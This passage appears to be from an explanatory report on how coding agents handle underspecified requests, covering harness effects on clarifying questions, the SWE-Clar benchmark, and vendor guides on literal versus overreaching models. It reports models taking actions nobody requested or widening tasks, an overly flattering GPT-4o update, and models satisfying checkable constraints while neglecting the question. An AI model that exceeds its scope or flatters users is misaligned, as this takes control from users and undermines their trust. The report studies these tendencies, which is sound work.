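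The same model, Codex-5.1-mini, ended in a question three times as often in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, as in the open-source harness OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit tool for it. Testing a model in only one harness could therefore make it seem much more or less willing to ask than it would be in another.

Despite the extra questions, the share of runs with an overstep was almost the same in both harnesses, and safe completions were less common in Codex (15.5%) than in OpenCode (25.3%). The extra questions may have come mainly in runs where the model would otherwise have acted correctly or stopped. The harnesses also differ in other ways, so the question tool may not be the cause.

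### When an agent has to ask

Some requests omit so much that even an excellent guess would fail. Li, Wang and colleagues (*SWE-Clar*, 2026) built 100 such tasks from real jobs on the freelancing site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent received an incomplete request for new software and could question a simulated client who knew the full requirements. The agent then had to build the software without further help and pass every acceptance test.

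The agents had instructions to clarify important details, so the benchmark measures how well they ask, not whether they would ask without being told to. The table gives the share of tasks that two of the models completed under each of three conditions.

| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request only | 6% | 5% |
| Incomplete request, with questions to the client | 49% | 39% |
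| All requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered 62% of the performance lost to incomplete information for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The rest was lost because the agents didn't ask about some requirements, misunderstood them or failed to apply them. Even with full information, the agents failed to solve at least a quarter of the tasks, which reflects limits in their programming ability rather than in how they fill gaps.

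Across nine models, completion rates ranged from 39% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 67% for GPT-6 Astra, with Claude Opus 5 at 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%. The differences among the top three are within the margin of error. GPT-6 Astra helped construct the tasks and tests, which may have given it a small advantage.

Li and colleagues also questioned each agent about the requirements in a separate run, so that the questions couldn't give hints to the agent writing the software. Understanding a requirement helped but didn't guarantee that the agent would build it. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its software passed the corresponding tests 86–91% of the time, compared with 34–68% when the explanation was wrong. The agents also gave wrong explanations for 3–6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client later disclosed in full.

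These results show that current models ask far fewer questions by default than would help them. The database models left many choices unmentioned, and GPT-5.4 usually answered ambiguous questions immediately. But newer coding agents, when told to ask, can ask enough questions to raise their task completion rate from about 5% to 40% or more.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell developers

Anthropic, Claude's developer, has described its models as literal since at least 2025. Its guide to the Claude 4 models said that they were trained to follow instructions more precisely than earlier generations, and that customers who wanted the earlier models' "above and beyond" behaviour might have to request it. For the prompt "Create an analytics dashboard", the guide recommended adding a request for as many relevant features as possible, which someone asking for a dashboard may well want even without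 saying so.

Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, gives a clearer example of literalism. If a programmer asks, "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes only suggest them, even if the programmer wanted it to make them. The guide also provides two opposite instructions that developers can copy. One is to infer the most useful action and carry it out, and the other is to give information and recommendations when the user's intent is unclear. The same trained model can therefore handle a gap either way, depending on developer instructions that the user may never see.

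Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* gives the strongest description of literalism. According to the guide, the model interprets prompts literally, especially at lower effort settings, which limit how much work it puts into a response. It "does not infer requests you didn't make", and it won't extend an instruction from one item to the rest unless instructed to. Anthropic presents this as an advantage for businesses that need predictable output from carefully written prompts.

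This predictability has a drawback, which Anthropic illustrates with code review. If a prompt tells Opus 4.8 to report only serious problems, the model may find a lesser bug and leave it out because it falls below the threshold. Earlier models followed such an instruction less strictly and so reported more bugs. The person who wrote the prompt may have wanted fewer trivial comments but still wanted to hear about real faults.

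Opus 4.8 also has strong defaults for details the prompt leaves out. Without instructions about style, it tends to design web pages with cream backgrounds, serif type and terracotta accents. Anthropic warns that this style suits a restaurant better than a hospital or a bank. Telling the model to avoid cream usually produces another fixed palette. Even a model that follows instructions literally has to choose some colours for a web page, and Opus 4.8 makes much the same choice for everyone. Anthropic recommends having the model propose four designs and let the user choose.

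The guides for later models describe nearly the opposite problem. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* lists handling ambiguity among the model's improvements over Opus 4.8, but also says that the model sometimes takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email or making backup branches of code. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model may widen a task, add steps or apply its own judgement about what the task should be. Both guides recommend stating the limits of the task.

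Fable 5 still benefits from being told why someone wants something. Anthropic recommends naming the larger project, the people it is for and what they need, so that the model has less to infer. Anthropic also says the model should generally pause to ask only about irreversible actions, real changes of scope or information that only the user can give. If nobody is available to reply, it advises developers to tell the model to proceed with reversible actions that follow from the original request.

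The newest models seem to have changed again. Anthropic lists "initiative and scope" among the differences between Sonnet 5.5 and Sonnet 5, and approvals and "caution that builds up" among the differences between Fable 5.2 and earlier models. These headings show that the company still considers the balance between acting and holding back worth explaining for each release, but they don't show which way the balance moved.

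OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* addresses a different kind of gap, the choice of method. It recommends describing the desired outcome and letting the model choose an efficient way to reach it, so the person still has to state the goal. For the cover letter, this would mean asking for a letter that meets the museum's requirements and letting the model choose what to cut. The archivist actually asked for the letter to be shortened, without describing the desired outcome.

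Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) says that when Claude encounters something the prompt doesn't cover, it decides by its "best guess of what I want". This describes inferred intent as the aim but reports no measurement. The prompting guides also describe most of these tendencies without figures, and each compares a model mainly with its predecessors. "Literal" in a Claude guide therefore means more literal than an earlier Claude, and can't be used to rank Claude against GPT models.

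### Side effect or product decision

Some models may follow requests literally as a side effect of training that rewards whatever a program can check, as in the experiments where models met a stated constraint but neglected the question. Or a company may want literal models because its customers run the same prompt thousands of times and need consistent output.

Anthropic's statement that it trained Claude 4 for precise instruction following supports the second explanation, at least for that generation. Anthropic doesn't say how it did this, and it could have used demonstrations, preference comparisons, program-checked constraints or some combination of them. Both explanations can be true, because a product decision has to be carried out through some kind of training. A company that found its model had become more literal by accident could still advertise this as precision.

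Anthropic describes Claude 4 as precise, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as prone to adding files and features that nobody requested, Opus 4.8 as literal, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 as inclined to do too much. Reasoning training alone does not easily explain this pattern. If it always made models more literal, and developers used more of it each year, literalism should have increased steadily. The pattern better fits a company that keeps adjusting how literally its models follow requests, but this evidence is only suggestive because the amount of reasoning training in each model is not public.

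Opus 4.8 is most literal at low effort, when it presumably reasons least, which also suggests that long reasoning itself does not make the model literal. More reasoning may help the model work out what a prompt implies, or Anthropic may have trained it to treat low effort as an instruction to do only what the user asked. The guide partly supports the second explanation, since it describes the model as respecting effort levels strictly and presents the narrower scope as good for speed and cost.

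Other habits look much more like side effects. A company seems to have little reason to choose cream backgrounds for business software, and Anthropic supplies instructions for suppressing them. The same is true of the unnecessary features in Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Rewards from programming tests might even encourage those features, because extra error handling rarely makes a program fail a test and occasionally helps it pass. RLVR could therefore also lead a model to exceed a request, though this is only a guess because Anthropic doesn't give a cause.

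Some of the behaviour comes from decisions made after training. Codex-5.1-mini asked far more questions in one harness than in another, and GPT-5.4 made far fewer wrong assumptions with a different prompt. Commercial database assistants also differ by design. According to Xu and colleagues, Snowflake's assistant rejects questions that a classifier marks as ambiguous, while Databricks' assistant asks for clarification when a customer has instructed it to. Someone who used only these products could easily mistake a product team's decision for a result of the model's training.

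Companies probably choose how closely a model follows instructions, while many of its defaults for unstated details are probably by-products of training that companies discover later and then keep, correct or document. A tendency to give answers that users are likely to approve of can also be a by-product. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was excessively flattering, evidently because the company hadn't wanted training to have that effect.
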